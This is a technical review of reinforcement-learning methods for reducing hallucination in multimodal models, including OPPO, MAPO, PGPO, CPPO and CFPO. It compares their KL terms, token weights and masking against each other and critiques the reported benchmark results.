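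The program then sets 70% of the video to zero and leaves the sound and subtitles intact. As in PAPO, the policy scores the response it has already written a second time, now with the masked input. The same happens with 70% of the sound set to zero. If $\tilde x_V$ is the prompt with masked video and $\tilde x_A$ the prompt with masked sound, the added term is

$$J_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{t \in T_V} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x_V, y_{<t})\big) + \sum_{t \in T_A} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x_A, y_{<t})\big).$$

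Training maximises

$$J_{\text{OPPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma J_{\text{mask}},$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.008. (Han and colleagues write this weight as $\beta$, the letter used here for the weight of the reference penalty.) The formula sums over tokens while PAPO's averages over them, so the two methods' weights are not directly comparable.

Suppose the policy gives "smiling" a probability of 0.7 with the full input and 0.3 with masked video. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.34. Suppose "calm" has a probability of 0.6 with the full input and still 0.5 with masked sound, because the smile and the subtitles suggest a calm voice. The divergence is about 0.02. The KL term rewards the policy for widening both gaps, so it becomes less likely to describe her voice as calm when the sound is masked.

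This term has a plus sign in the objective, so training increases the divergence. Han and colleagues call the term a "KL penalty" in their abstract, which wrongly suggests that training keeps the divergence small.

The KL term covers only clauses that resemble an annotated cue. If the policy falsely says that she waved and no cue mentions her hands, that clause may match nothing. The term then doesn't apply to it, even though the method should discourage such statements. OPPO mostly trains the policy to base its well-supported statements on the right modality, in the hope that unsupported ones will become rarer too.

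A matched statement can also be false, because embedding models can place contradictory phrases about the same subject close together. For example, "she is frowning" might match a cue about a neutral expression. The term also applies to rollouts with wrong answers, as in PAPO.

*DSPO* (2026), another method for emotion models, tests individual cues by masking specific regions of an image and measuring how much the probability of the predicted emotion changes. Training then rewards cues that affect the prediction and penalizes invented ones. This tests whether the evidence matters for the conclusion, whereas OPPO tests whether the statement depends on the modality it describes. For example, a real smile that doesn't affect the predicted emotion could pass OPPO's test but fail *DSPO*'s.

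### What the reward and the KL term contribute

Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni with plain GRPO, then added the cue reward, and then added different KL terms to that reward. The version of PAPO in the table masks video and sound together. PAPO-dual masks them separately, as OPPO does, but applies both KL terms to every token. All figures are percentages. The middle columns show the share of annotated cues that the reasoning mentions and the share of MEP-Bench questions about hidden video or sound that the model answers correctly. The last column shows the average over nine emotion datasets.

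| Training | Cues mentioned | Hidden video | Hidden sound | Emotion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.00 | 59.2 | 33.0 | 77.87 |
| GRPO + cue reward | 62.55 | 64.8 | 39.4 | 79.45 |
| GRPO + cue reward + PAPO | 58.29 | 62.0 | 34.6 | 79.34 |
| GRPO + cue reward + PAPO-dual | 60.58 | 65.2 | 34.8 | 79.23 |
| GRPO + cue reward + selective KL (OPPO) | 70.44 | 76.4 | 50.6 | 81.05 |

The cue reward alone improves the results in every column, and the selective KL term adds larger gains on the questions about hidden input (11.6 points for video and 11.2 for sound). Gains this large are unlikely to come from the choice of questions. The table has no row for the KL term without the cue reward, so it doesn't show whether the term would help on its own.

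The rise in cues mentioned is harder to interpret because the benchmark, like the reward, matches cues by cosine similarity, using the same family of embedding models. The cue reward therefore trains the policy on something very close to the test. A term that does not measure coverage adds another 8 points, which also needs explaining. The researchers argue that forcing evidence to carry more information from the video and sound makes higher rewards possible.

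The emotion score of 81.05 seems slightly too high, since the nine printed scores average 80.94. Either way, the gain over plain GRPO is about 3 points. Nearly all of it comes from four datasets in which each clip has one basic emotion, where the average rose from 72.4% to 78.9%. The averages for sentiment (whether the speaker is positive or negative) and for fine-grained emotions each rose by 0.3 points. For basic emotions, an answer counts as correct if any of its words belongs to the right category, so listing more emotions can raise the score. Han and colleagues do not report how many emotions the models list.

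The researchers also compare OPPO with AffectGPT-R1, which scored 75.60% when they retrained it on Qwen2.5-Omni. OPPO scores 5.45 points higher, but plain GRPO accounts for 2.27 of those points, mainly because Han and colleagues divided the data differently between imitation and reinforcement learning. The published average for AffectGPT-R1 is 79.98%, but Lian and colleagues chose the best saved version of the model separately for each dataset, while OPPO uses one version for all. OPPO's average is still higher, although the published AffectGPT-R1 scores are better on five of the nine datasets.

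On MME-Emotion, a separate benchmark that also rates reasoning, OPPO scored 49.5% and plain GRPO 45.3%, with gains on all eight tasks. A language model judge rated the reasoning 68.1% for OPPO and 62.7% for GRPO, but this rating is not a count of false statements. The clips had no masks, so the improvement is not limited to damaged input.

Han and colleagues also tried using a language model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-Instruct, to judge the evidence and reward it. When the judge scored the whole reasoning from 1 to 10, the trained policy averaged 77.75% on the emotion tasks, no better than plain GRPO. When it checked each cue separately, the average was 78.28%, below the 79.45% for the embedding-based reward. The embeddings took 0.07 seconds per sample, compared with 0.35 for the cue-by-cue judge. The researchers give no MEP-Bench scores for the judges, so this comparison covers only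 emotion recognition.

### Does selecting tokens make the difference?

PAPO-dual is the closest comparison for the claim about selection, because it uses the same cue reward and also masks each modality separately. Its lower scores suggest that the choice of tokens matters a lot. Han and colleagues write that the two uniform terms reduce both utilization and faithfulness. This is true of PAPO, but true of PAPO-dual only for the cues and the sound questions. On the video questions, PAPO-dual scores 65.2%, slightly above the 64.8% for the cue reward alone.

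The comparison may still favour OPPO, because the researchers tested five weights for the selective term and do not report a similar search for the uniform terms. Wang and colleagues recommend different weights for PAPO at different model sizes. A weight that suits a few clauses may be wrong for a whole response, especially when one formula sums over tokens and the other averages over them.

OPPO's own weight had a large effect:

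| Weight of the selective KL term | Cues mentioned | Hidden video | Hidden sound | Emotion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 60.56 | 63.6 | 39.8 | 79.69 |
| 0.004 | 61.53 | 70.6 | 40.8 | 79.90 |
| 0.006 | 62.98 | 73.0 | 45.2 | 80.03 |
| 0.008 | 70.44 | 76.4 | 50.6 | 81.05 |
| 0.010 | 69.97 | 73.8 | 46.8 | 80.81 |

At the lowest weight, the results are close to those of the cue reward alone. Both faithfulness scores rise steadily as the weight increases to 0.008. This is good evidence that the selective term causes the improvement, since a lucky training run would not produce this pattern. A similar table for PAPO-dual would show whether a better weight could close the gap.

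*CPPO* (Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to PAPO and tests selection more directly, though for a different loss. Its method trains the policy to keep its predictions when an image changes slightly, such as by a small rotation, and to change them when most of the image is missing. It uses the policy's own uncertainty instead of annotated cues to choose tokens, and uses only rollouts with above-average rewards.

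Several training runs of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on the Geometry3K problems differed only in the share of tokens that the extra loss covered. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was as follows.

| Share of tokens covered | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 34.7 |
| 5% | 31.6 |
| 25% | 37.0 |
| 50% | 38.6 |
| 75% | 36.6 |
| 100% | 36.2 |

Applying the signal to half the tokens scored 2.4 points higher than applying it to all of them. Applying it to all tokens still beat plain GRPO, but applying it to only the top 5% did worse than GRPO. Selection can therefore help, but a narrower selection isn't always better, even if a few tokens account for most of the dependence on the image. Rezaei and colleagues measured accuracy on visual reasoning problems, so their result supports selection as a way to improve training but isn't direct evidence about hallucination.

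OPPO's similarity threshold also changes how many tokens the KL term covers. Han and colleagues tried five values:

| Similarity threshold | Cues mentioned | Hidden video | Hidden sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60.73 | 68.4 | 46.4 |
| 0.45 | 60.62 | 68.2 | 44.6 |
| 0.50 | 70.44 | 76.4 | 50.6 |
| 0.55 | 71.77 | 72.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.60 | 72.54 | 68.0 | 46.6 |

The researchers explain that a low threshold lets in too many unrelated clauses and makes the method more like PAPO, while a high one leaves too few tokens for the KL term. The scores on hidden video and sound fit this explanation. However, the threshold also determines which cues earn a reward, so the experiment changes two things at once. The number of cues mentioned rises until the threshold reaches 0.60, the value the benchmark uses, as one would expect if the policy learned to produce the kind of match the benchmark counts.

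### How much to hide

Han and colleagues chose a mask ratio of 0.7, which gave the best results for hidden video, cues mentioned and emotion tasks, but a ratio of 0.6 did better on hidden sound.

| Mask ratio | Cues mentioned | Hidden video | Hidden sound | Emotion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68.94 | 75.2 | 55.2 | 80.77 |
| 0.7 | 70.44 | 76.4 | 50.6 | 81.05 |
| 0.8 | 68.92 | 73.6 | 50.2 | 80.75 |
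| 0.9 | 69.32 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 80.55 |
| 1.0 | 67.53 | 69.6 | 48.2 | 80.34 |

The researchers conclude that hiding 90% or more is too aggressive. That seems right on the whole, but hiding everything did better than hiding 90%, by 5.4 points for video and 7.4 for sound. There is no obvious reason for this, so some of the difference may be variation between training runs. If so, differences of a few points elsewhere in these tables mean little. The gains from adding the selective term are larger, but repeated runs would make them more convincing.

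The emotion scores vary by less than a point across mask ratios. A model can evidently become much better or worse at the questions about hidden input while recognising emotions almost equally well.

### What remains after OPPO

After training with OPPO, the model still gets 247 of the 500 questions about hidden sound wrong (49.4%), compared with 335 after plain GRPO. It therefore still claims to hear things in roughly half the cases designed to prompt such claims. For hidden video, the errors fell from 204 to 118. Han and colleagues, who report these figures, do not examine the remaining errors or explain why sound is so much harder than video.

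The test also resembles the training, since OPPO teaches the policy to withdraw claims about a modality when a program has set most of it to zero, and MEP-Bench's questions are about evidence that a program has masked. A model might learn to be cautious when it recognises blank stretches of video or silence, without becoming more careful about intact clips. Every correct answer is "no", so a model could also score higher by answering "no" more often.

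The PAPO-dual result partly addresses the first concern. That model also processed masked video and masked sound throughout training but scored only 34.8% on the sound questions, so exposure to masked input alone does not explain OPPO's gain. The benchmark also differs in form from the training, because it asks yes/no questions, while training changes the words of a free description. Neither point shows that OPPO hallucinates less when nothing is hidden.

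In *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) test models on intact clips by splitting each free description into separate claims and checking each claim against the clip. The researchers, three of whom also worked on OPPO, argue that yes/no questions miss much of what happens in open descriptions, where one model may infer anger from a raised voice and another from a frown. They tested 19 models, but not OPPO.

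In Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions, they found that the clip did not support 6.4% of the claims about facial expressions and 24.8% of those about sound. For AffectGPT, a specialised emotion model, the rates were 37.7% and 53.0%. All the versions of Qwen2.5-Omni in the OPPO experiments had further training on emotion data, and Han and colleagues give no MEP-Bench score for the original to compare them with. If that training makes the model invent more evidence, part of OPPO's improvement may only reverse that increase.

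Clips in which face and voice disagree would provide another test without masks. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) describes a set of such clips. Several emotion models did much worse when the video conveyed the true emotion than when the sound did, which suggests that they relied too much on the voice. A model that reports a frown whenever someone sounds angry should fail on a clip with an angry voice and a neutral face. *EmotionHallucer* (2025), a benchmark of yes/no questions about emotions, would help with the concern about answering "no" because it reports accuracy on true and invented statements separately. OPPO has no published results on either benchmark.

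All of OPPO's results concern emotions. The nine datasets and the eight tasks of MME-Emotion show that it works across different kinds of emotion recognition, but none of them tests counting objects, reading a diagram or identifying an instrument. Evidence tokens may be easier to find in emotion recognition, where most cues come from a face, a body or a voice. Han and colleagues also trained only one base model, Qwen2.5-Omni, so their experiments can't show whether it suits the method unusually well or badly.

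Han and colleagues also do not offer a version that works without annotated reasoning. Both the cue reward and the choice of tokens start from the written paragraph that accompanies each training clip, and GPT-5 can extract only evidence already described there. Many other training sets have no such text. Wang and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues, for example, trained their models on questions with answers, which are enough to score a response but not to identify the clauses that report what the image shows.

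## Can those statements be found without annotated evidence?

Methods without annotated evidence can find only some of those statements. Several use the policy's own predictions to see which words change when the image or sound is missing, then use this to decide which tokens to train hardest. OPPO instead uses annotated cues to look for clauses that make a claim about the input. A word can be part of such a claim without depending on the input. If a model mentions a nonexistent frown because one is likely in context, hiding the picture hardly changes that prediction, so methods without annotations tend to miss it.

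Suppose a model is given a photo of a neutral-faced man in a red coat, along with text about a passenger complaining about a late train. It outputs, "Well, a man in a red coat is frowning, so he must be angry." "Well" is filler, "angry" is an inference, and the frown is a hallucination. The table gives invented probabilities for six of the words, grouping all the alternatives to each word into one. The entropy change is the entropy without the photo minus the entropy with it. The last column is the KL divergence of the prediction with the photo from the one without it.

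| Word | Probability with photo | Probability without photo | Entropy change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| man | 0.95 | 0.60 | +0.47 | 0.33 |
| red | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.65 |
| coat | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.35 | 0.31 |
| frowning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| angry | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.18 | 0.04 |

Both measures pick out "man", because the photo shows something the text left open. Only the KL divergence picks out "red". Without the photo, the model gives one other colour a probability close to 1, and with the photo it gives red an equally high probability. The entropy change is therefore zero, but the KL divergence is the largest in the table. In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) use this kind of switch to argue for the KL divergence over entropy. The photo makes "coat" less certain, since the garment might also be a jacket, so its entropy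 change is negative. For "frowning", both measures are zero.

### MAPO's token weights

Xiao and colleagues developed Modality-Aware Policy Optimization (MAPO) for questions about speech, music and other sounds. It aims to counter late-stage modality collapse, the loss of attention to the recording in long responses. MAPO changes GRPO by giving more weight to tokens whose entropy the recording changes and by penalizing low attention to the recording late in the response.

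The entropy change at token $t$ is

$$\Delta h_t = H\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{text}}, y_{<t})\big) - H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x_{\text{text}}$ is the prompt without the recording. Both models read the same response up to that point. If the response already mentions hooves, a model that can't hear may predict "wagon" easily, and $\Delta h_t$ for that word will be small. The measure therefore captures only what the recording adds to the words already written.

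The text-only reference is the frozen starting model that GRPO keeps for its reference penalty. Reusing it saves memory, but the difference in entropy between the policy and the reference then reflects training as well as the recording. If training has made the policy more certain of a stock phrase such as "evaluating the options", the two entropies will differ on that phrase even though it has nothing to do with the sound. When analyzing finished models, the researchers avoid this by comparing the same model with and without the recording.

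MAPO turns the entropy changes into weights:

$$w_t = \min\left(T\,\frac{\exp(|\Delta h_t|/\tau)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\exp(|\Delta h_s|/\tau)},\ 5\right), \qquad \tau = \log T.$$

The absolute value means that a word counts whether the recording makes the model more certain of it or less. Before the cap of 5, the weights average 1. MAPO then replaces GRPO's plain average over the tokens of a rollout with a weighted one:

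$$J_w = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\sum_t w_{i,t}\,\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)}{\sum_t w_{i,t}}\right].$$

These weights are mild. In a response of 450 tokens, $\tau$ is about 6.1, so a token with an entropy change of 2 gets only 1.39 times the weight of a token with no change. If the recording hardly affects most of the response, a token needs an entropy change of nearly 10 to reach the cap. With a vocabulary the size of Qwen2.5-Omni's, entropy can't exceed 11.9, so the cap will rarely apply.

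Training treats the weights as constants, so the policy can't gain by getting worse at predicting without sound, as it can under PAPO's uniform KL term. But a weight only multiplies the advantage and doesn't measure whether the word is true. If the policy mistakes a creaking door for a scream and still answers correctly, MAPO reinforces "scream" more than GRPO would.

### MAPO's attention loss

The weights can't help much where the policy has already stopped using the recording, because the entropy changes there are small. MAPO therefore adds a loss based on $a_t$, the audio attention mass at token $t$:

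$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} c_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t}\frac{t}{T_i}\,v_{i,t}\,\big(-\log(a_{i,t}+\epsilon)\big).$$

The last factor is large when attention to the recording is low, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps it finite. The sum covers only the $N_i$ tokens in words that a standard part-of-speech tagger labels as nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, numbers or unclassified words, such as imitations of sounds. The factor $t/T_i$ makes the loss grow towards the end of the response. The weight $v_{i,t}$ is largest where the recording changes the entropy least, which is the opposite of $w_{i,t}$.

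The factor $c_i$ makes the attention loss much weaker for right answers. To compute it, MAPO takes the rollout's advantage, multiplies it by 0.1 if the answer is right, and caps its absolute value at 3. For example, if one of four rollouts is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the others' are −0.58, so the factor is 0.17 for the right rollout and 0.58 for each wrong one. If all rollouts earn the same reward, the attention loss is zero.

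The full objective is

$$J_{\text{MAPO}} = J_w - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \eta L_{\text{attn}},$$

with $\eta = 0.1$ in the main experiments.

The attention loss comes closest of any signal in these methods to targeting confident hallucinations, because it gives a high weight $v$ to a content word like "frowning" when the input doesn't affect it. But the policy can satisfy the loss by attending to the recording and still write the same word. One attention head in each of the last five layers is enough, because $a_t$ takes the highest value among the heads of each layer. The loss also applies to harmless content words that don't need the recording, such as "options".

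### What MAPO improves

Xiao and colleagues started from Qwen3-Omni-Thinking and first trained it on AVQA, a set of questions about everyday videos. When they trained all the parameters, they then continued with about 29,000 audio questions. They rewarded each response for correctness, format, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. A text-only language model judged that agreement, so the reward did not check the reasoning against the recording.

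The table shows average accuracy on four audio benchmarks (MMAU, MMAR, MMSU and MMAU-Pro).

| Parameters trained | Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A small added set | GRPO | 69.48 |
| A small added set | MAPO, token weights only | 70.46 |
| A small added set | MAPO, weights and attention loss | 71.39 |
| All | GRPO | 70.95 |
| All | MAPO, attention loss on all words | 72.39 |
| All | MAPO | 73.25 |

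Each half of the method adds about one point. These differences are large compared with the variation across three random seeds, since the averages have a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points. If the seeds affected only how the models sampled answers, and not the training runs, the true uncertainty is greater. The researchers did not test the attention loss without the token weights.

MAPO also gained more from the additional data than GRPO did. With all parameters trained on AVQA alone, GRPO averaged 70.94% and MAPO 71.88%. Adding the 29,000 further questions raised MAPO's average by 1.4 points but barely raised GRPO's.

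The comparison with other models is less impressive. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, a sister model that answers briefly, averages 71.7% on the same benchmarks without any of this training, and so outperforms the GRPO-trained reasoning model. MAPO beats Qwen3-Omni-Instruct by 1.5 points overall but only ties with it on MMAR. Audio-DeepThinker, whose training questions MAPO reuses, scores higher than MAPO on MMAU and MMAR but lower on MMSU.

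Some of MAPO's gains are in skills other than hearing. On MMSU, it improved on its starting model by 2.2 points in perception and 4.0 in reasoning. The largest gain was in the part of MMAU-Pro that tests whether a model follows instructions about audio, where accuracy rose from 62% to 95%. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct already scores 90% there, so the starting model may have been bad at giving answers in the required format rather than at listening.

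The weight $\eta$ of the attention loss has a strong effect on how the policy behaves during training:

| Training | Training accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Audio attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.7 | 477 | – |
| Token weights only ($\eta = 0$) | 79.0 | 434 | 0.025 |
| $\eta = 0.05$ | 77.8 | 473 | 0.132 |
| $\eta = 0.1$ | 76.8 | 525 | 0.360 |
| $\eta = 0.5$ | 74.2 | 542 | 0.329 |

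With the token weights alone, the policy does best on the training questions and writes the shortest responses. Adding the attention loss lowers accuracy in training but raises it on the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues infer that the loss keeps the policy from learning shortcuts that work only on the training questions. Attention also rises from 0.025 to 0.360, but the loss directly rewards higher attention, so the rise is not independent evidence that the policy uses the audio more.

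### Does MAPO make the policy use the recording?

To test this, the researchers replaced the recording with silence or with a recording from another question, or removed it. From each benchmark, MMAU and MMSU, they used 200 random questions and another 200 that the untrained Qwen3-Omni gets wrong without sound. The table shows accuracy in percent on the questions that require sound.

| Benchmark | Training | Right recording | Silence | Another recording | No audio |
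|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | GRPO | 60 | 21 | 30 | 20 |
| MMAU | MAPO | 67 | 17 | 27 | 12 |
| MMSU | GRPO | 44 | 26 | 23 | 9 |
| MMSU | MAPO | 47 | 25 | 23 | 5 |

Without the right recording, MAPO's accuracy drops more than GRPO's in all twelve comparisons, by 2 to 15 points. Much of this difference comes from MAPO's better scores with the right recording. On the random MMSU questions, for example, MAPO drops 9.5 points more than GRPO when the recording is replaced with silence, but 8 of those points come from its higher starting score. MAPO also scores lower than GRPO in ten of the twelve conditions without the right recording, which suggests that its guesses from the text alone are less accurate, as we would expect from a policy that relies more on sound.

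In a further test, the researchers hid half of each recording. Accuracy was 70.7% when they hid the parts to which MAPO gave the most attention, 77.6% when they hid random parts, and 84.6% when they hid the parts with the least attention. So the attention falls mostly on sounds that matter for the answer. But with the token weights alone, the three figures were 71.2%, 75.8% and 78.8%. When less of the recording was hidden, the two versions differed little in how much the most-attended parts mattered.

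In one printed example, the full version no longer gives a false description of a recording of a horse-drawn wagon. The starting model and the version with only token weights both describe the metallic clatter of wheels on rail joints and answer "train". The starting model adds that there are no hoof sounds. The full version describes irregular, hoof-like sounds and answers correctly.

Nobody counted such descriptions, however. Xiao and colleagues present MAPO as a remedy for hallucination, but they used no hallucination benchmark, and they acknowledge that their tests don't establish whether each reasoning step is faithful to the audio. Invented sounds could easily be counted in the responses to silent recordings, since those recordings contain no sounds to describe.

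MAPO also depends on a model that already reasons at length. When the researchers applied it to Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, the reward rose during training, but accuracy on MMAU fell from 76.5% to 75.9%. With plain GRPO, the model's average reasoning shrank from 63 words to fewer than 2. In one case, its reasoning was just the word "sheep", followed by the answer "sheep". MAPO kept the reasoning at about 54 words, but most of them were too generic to depend on the recording, so the method could use few of them.

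MAPO adds about 11% to the training time, and nothing to the cost of using the trained model except where its responses are longer.

### Stronger weights from KL divergence

Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization, or PGPO, applies the idea of token weights to images. It comes from Ye, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested models on muted instruments. PGPO scores each response twice, as PAPO does, but in the second pass it blocks all attention to the image. The tokens keep their positions, which would shift if the program removed the image from the sequence. The signal is the KL divergence

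$$S_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{text}}, y_{<t})\big),$$

which PGPO estimates from the sampled token.

A few tokens have very large divergences, so PGPO first takes $\log(1+S_t)$. It then rescales the results within each response so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $I_t$ is the rescaled value, the weight is

$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} I_t/0.4 & \text{if } I_t < 0.4,\\[2pt] 1 + 2\,(I_t-0.4)/0.6 & \text{if } I_t \ge 0.4.\end{cases}$$

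Finally, PGPO rescales the weights to average 1 and multiplies each token's advantage by its weight. As in MAPO, the signal determines how strongly the answer's reward affects each token, and the policy receives no reward for increasing the divergence itself.

PGPO's weights vary far more than MAPO's. Suppose 90 of a response's 100 tokens have $I_t = 0.05$ and the other ten have $I_t = 0.8$. PGPO gives each of the 90 a weight of 0.36 and each of the ten a weight of 6.7, almost 19 times as much.

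Ye and colleagues checked whether the signal identifies the words that depend on the image. They gave GPT-5 the image, the question and a response, and had it mark the words that nobody could infer without the image. Those words had a clearly higher average divergence than the rest. Numbers, nouns, verbs and adjectives also had higher divergences than other words. Both checks used the untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on diagram problems from MathVerse.

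The paper's headline gain of 18.7 points compares PGPO with the untrained models. Most of that comes from reinforcement learning in general, as the average accuracy over eight scores from seven benchmarks shows:

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.30 | 35.97 |
| GRPO | 43.77 | 50.90 |
| DAPO | 43.84 | 52.69 |
| PAPO | 45.19 | 53.58 |
| PGPO (with DAPO) | 46.00 | 54.70 |

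PGPO follows DAPO's training recipe, so DAPO is the fair baseline. PGPO scores about 2 points higher than DAPO at both model sizes, and about 1 point higher than PAPO. Adding PGPO's weights to GRPO instead raised the smaller model's average from 43.77% to 44.73%. Training with PGPO takes about 11% longer than with DAPO, but training DAPO for the same time raised its average by only 0.09 points.

On MathVerse, reducing the weights of tokens that don't depend on the image helped more than increasing the weights of those that do. The smaller model scored 58.8% with DAPO, 60.3% when PGPO only reduced weights, 59.0% when it only increased them, and 62.1% when it did both. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score to 56.1%, below DAPO's.

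None of these tests measures hallucination after training, but the group examined it in the untrained 3-billion-parameter model. They had the model describe 5,000 photos and used CHAIR to separate the objects it named into real and invented ones. On average, the words for invented objects depended less on the image than the words for real ones. This supports the view that many hallucinations come from the language prior. Because PGPO gives little weight to words that depend less on the image, it will often have little direct influence on the words for invented objects.

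### A contrastive loss

CPPO, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, uses an entropy change to select tokens and then trains those tokens with a separate loss. For each response, it damages the image either by masking 80% of its patches or by cropping it to 30% of its area. It then computes the rise in entropy at every token,

$$\Delta H_t = H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x, y_{<t})\big) - H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

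and selects the half of the tokens with the largest rises. Unlike MAPO, it ignores tokens whose entropy falls. The researchers support this choice with a proof that links a rise in entropy to the information the image provides. But the relation holds on average over many images, and a particular image can make a particular word less certain, like "coat" in the example.

The loss compares three predictions for each selected token. Let $D^-$ be the KL divergence between the predictions with the original and the damaged image. Let $D^+$ be the divergence between the predictions with the original and a harmlessly altered image, for example one with a small rotation or a change of colour. The loss is

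$$\ell_t = \log\Big(1+\exp\big((D^+ - D^-)/0.1\big)\Big).$$

The loss falls as $D^-$ grows and $D^+$ shrinks. If $D^+$ is 0.02, for example, the loss is 0.55 when $D^-$ is 0.05 but only 0.03 when $D^-$ is 0.38. Once the damaged image clearly changes the prediction, increasing $D^-$ further barely lowers the loss, whereas PAPO's term keeps rewarding a larger divergence.

Restricting the loss to rollouts with above-average rewards helped more than selecting tokens did. On the Geometry3K problems, applying the loss to every token of every rollout raised GRPO's average by only 0.3 points. Selecting half the tokens added another 1.6 points, and using only the above-average rollouts added 2.0 more.

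Rezaei and colleagues reason that good rollouts contain accurate, verified perceptions. That is too strong, because the reward checks only the answer.

With the larger ViRL39K training set, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.0% over seven benchmarks with CPPO, 37.8% with GRPO and 38.1% with PAPO. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2% with CPPO, 46.7% with GRPO and 46.8% with PAPO. Training with CPPO took 39% longer than with GRPO. Doubling GRPO's training time brought the smaller model to 39.5% on four of the benchmarks, still below CPPO's 40.5%, so extra time alone doesn't explain the gain.

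The researchers also tested how well the entropy rise identifies statements about the image. They used GPT-5 mini to extract those statements from responses of untrained Qwen2.5-VL models on four benchmarks, then measured how many words the statements shared with the selected tokens. The overlap was clearly greater than with randomly chosen tokens. The researchers call this a proof of concept because GPT-5 mini makes mistakes. The test also doesn't separate true statements from false ones. They show three examples in which CPPO corrects a misreading by GRPO but report no results on a hallucination benchmark.

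### Suppressing what the model attends to

*CFPO* (Counterfactual Policy Optimization; Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) selects parts of the image instead of words in the response. Like PAPO, it maximises a KL divergence over the whole response, but it changes the second pass. In each attention layer, it measures how much attention the question tokens give to each image token. For every connection whose weight is more than two standard deviations above the mean, it replaces the image token's content with the average of all image tokens.

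If $\pi_{\text{cf}}$ is the policy's prediction after this replacement, the objective is

$$J_{\text{CFPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{cf}}),$$

with $\gamma = 0.02$. The printed estimate of the divergence has the same inverted ratio as PAPO's.

The paper defines the mask so that it applies only to attention from the question to the image. Response tokens can still attend directly to the unaltered image. If the code follows this definition, the KL term measures only the visual information that reaches the response through the question, so a description drawn directly from the image could appear not to depend on the image.

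CFPO is the only one of these methods with a result on a hallucination benchmark, POPE, which asks yes/no questions. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The overall average covers ten benchmarks, including POPE.

| Training | Overall average | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.88 | 87.09 |
| PAPO with GRPO | 54.59 | 86.49 |
| CFPO with GRPO | 55.30 | 87.92 |
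| DAPO | 55.60 | 88.37 |
| PAPO with DAPO | 57.24 | 86.37 |
| CFPO with DAPO | 58.49 | 88.46 |

PAPO raises the overall average but lowers the POPE score by 0.6 points with GRPO and 2.0 with DAPO. Better visual reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee fewer errors about which objects are present. CFPO avoids this loss, but it gains only 0.8 points on POPE over GRPO and 0.1 over DAPO.

Even those small gains may not mean fewer hallucinations. Yu and colleagues report neither the share of "yes" answers nor separate scores for present and absent objects. In three of their printed examples, which have POPE's form, CFPO corrects a failure to notice an object that is there, rather than a hallucinated object. The questions ask whether the image contains a potted plant, a car or a refrigerator. The right answer is "yes" each time, but GRPO and PAPO answer "no".

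The untrained model scored 33.5% on POPE, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many of its answers lacked the required format. The rise to 87% after GRPO is therefore weak evidence that the model hallucinated less.

CFPO is the slowest of these methods. A training step took 1,002 seconds, compared with 650 for GRPO, because changing the attention layers prevents the program from using its fastest code.

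### Where a confident hallucination escapes

The signals differ widely on the same words in the sentence about the man in the red coat. The table applies MAPO, PGPO and CPPO to the six words as if they were the whole response. For all three, it uses the probabilities computed without the photo, although CPPO would normally damage the photo instead of removing it. Under plain GRPO, every word would have a weight of 1.

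| Word | MAPO: weight | PGPO: weight | CPPO: selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.91 | 0 | No |
| man | 1.18 | 0.80 | Yes |
| red | 0.91 | 4.34 | No |
| coat | 1.10 | 0.76 | No |
| frowning | 0.91 | 0 | No |
| angry | 1.00 | 0.10 | Yes |

The two entropy-based methods treat "red" like filler, although the model needed the photo to get it right. CPPO selects "angry", which is an inference, because the photo makes that word slightly more likely. PGPO concentrates on "red". None of these methods singles out "frowning", the only false word in the sentence. CFPO and PAPO apply their KL terms to every word, but those terms have no effect on a word that is equally likely in both passes.

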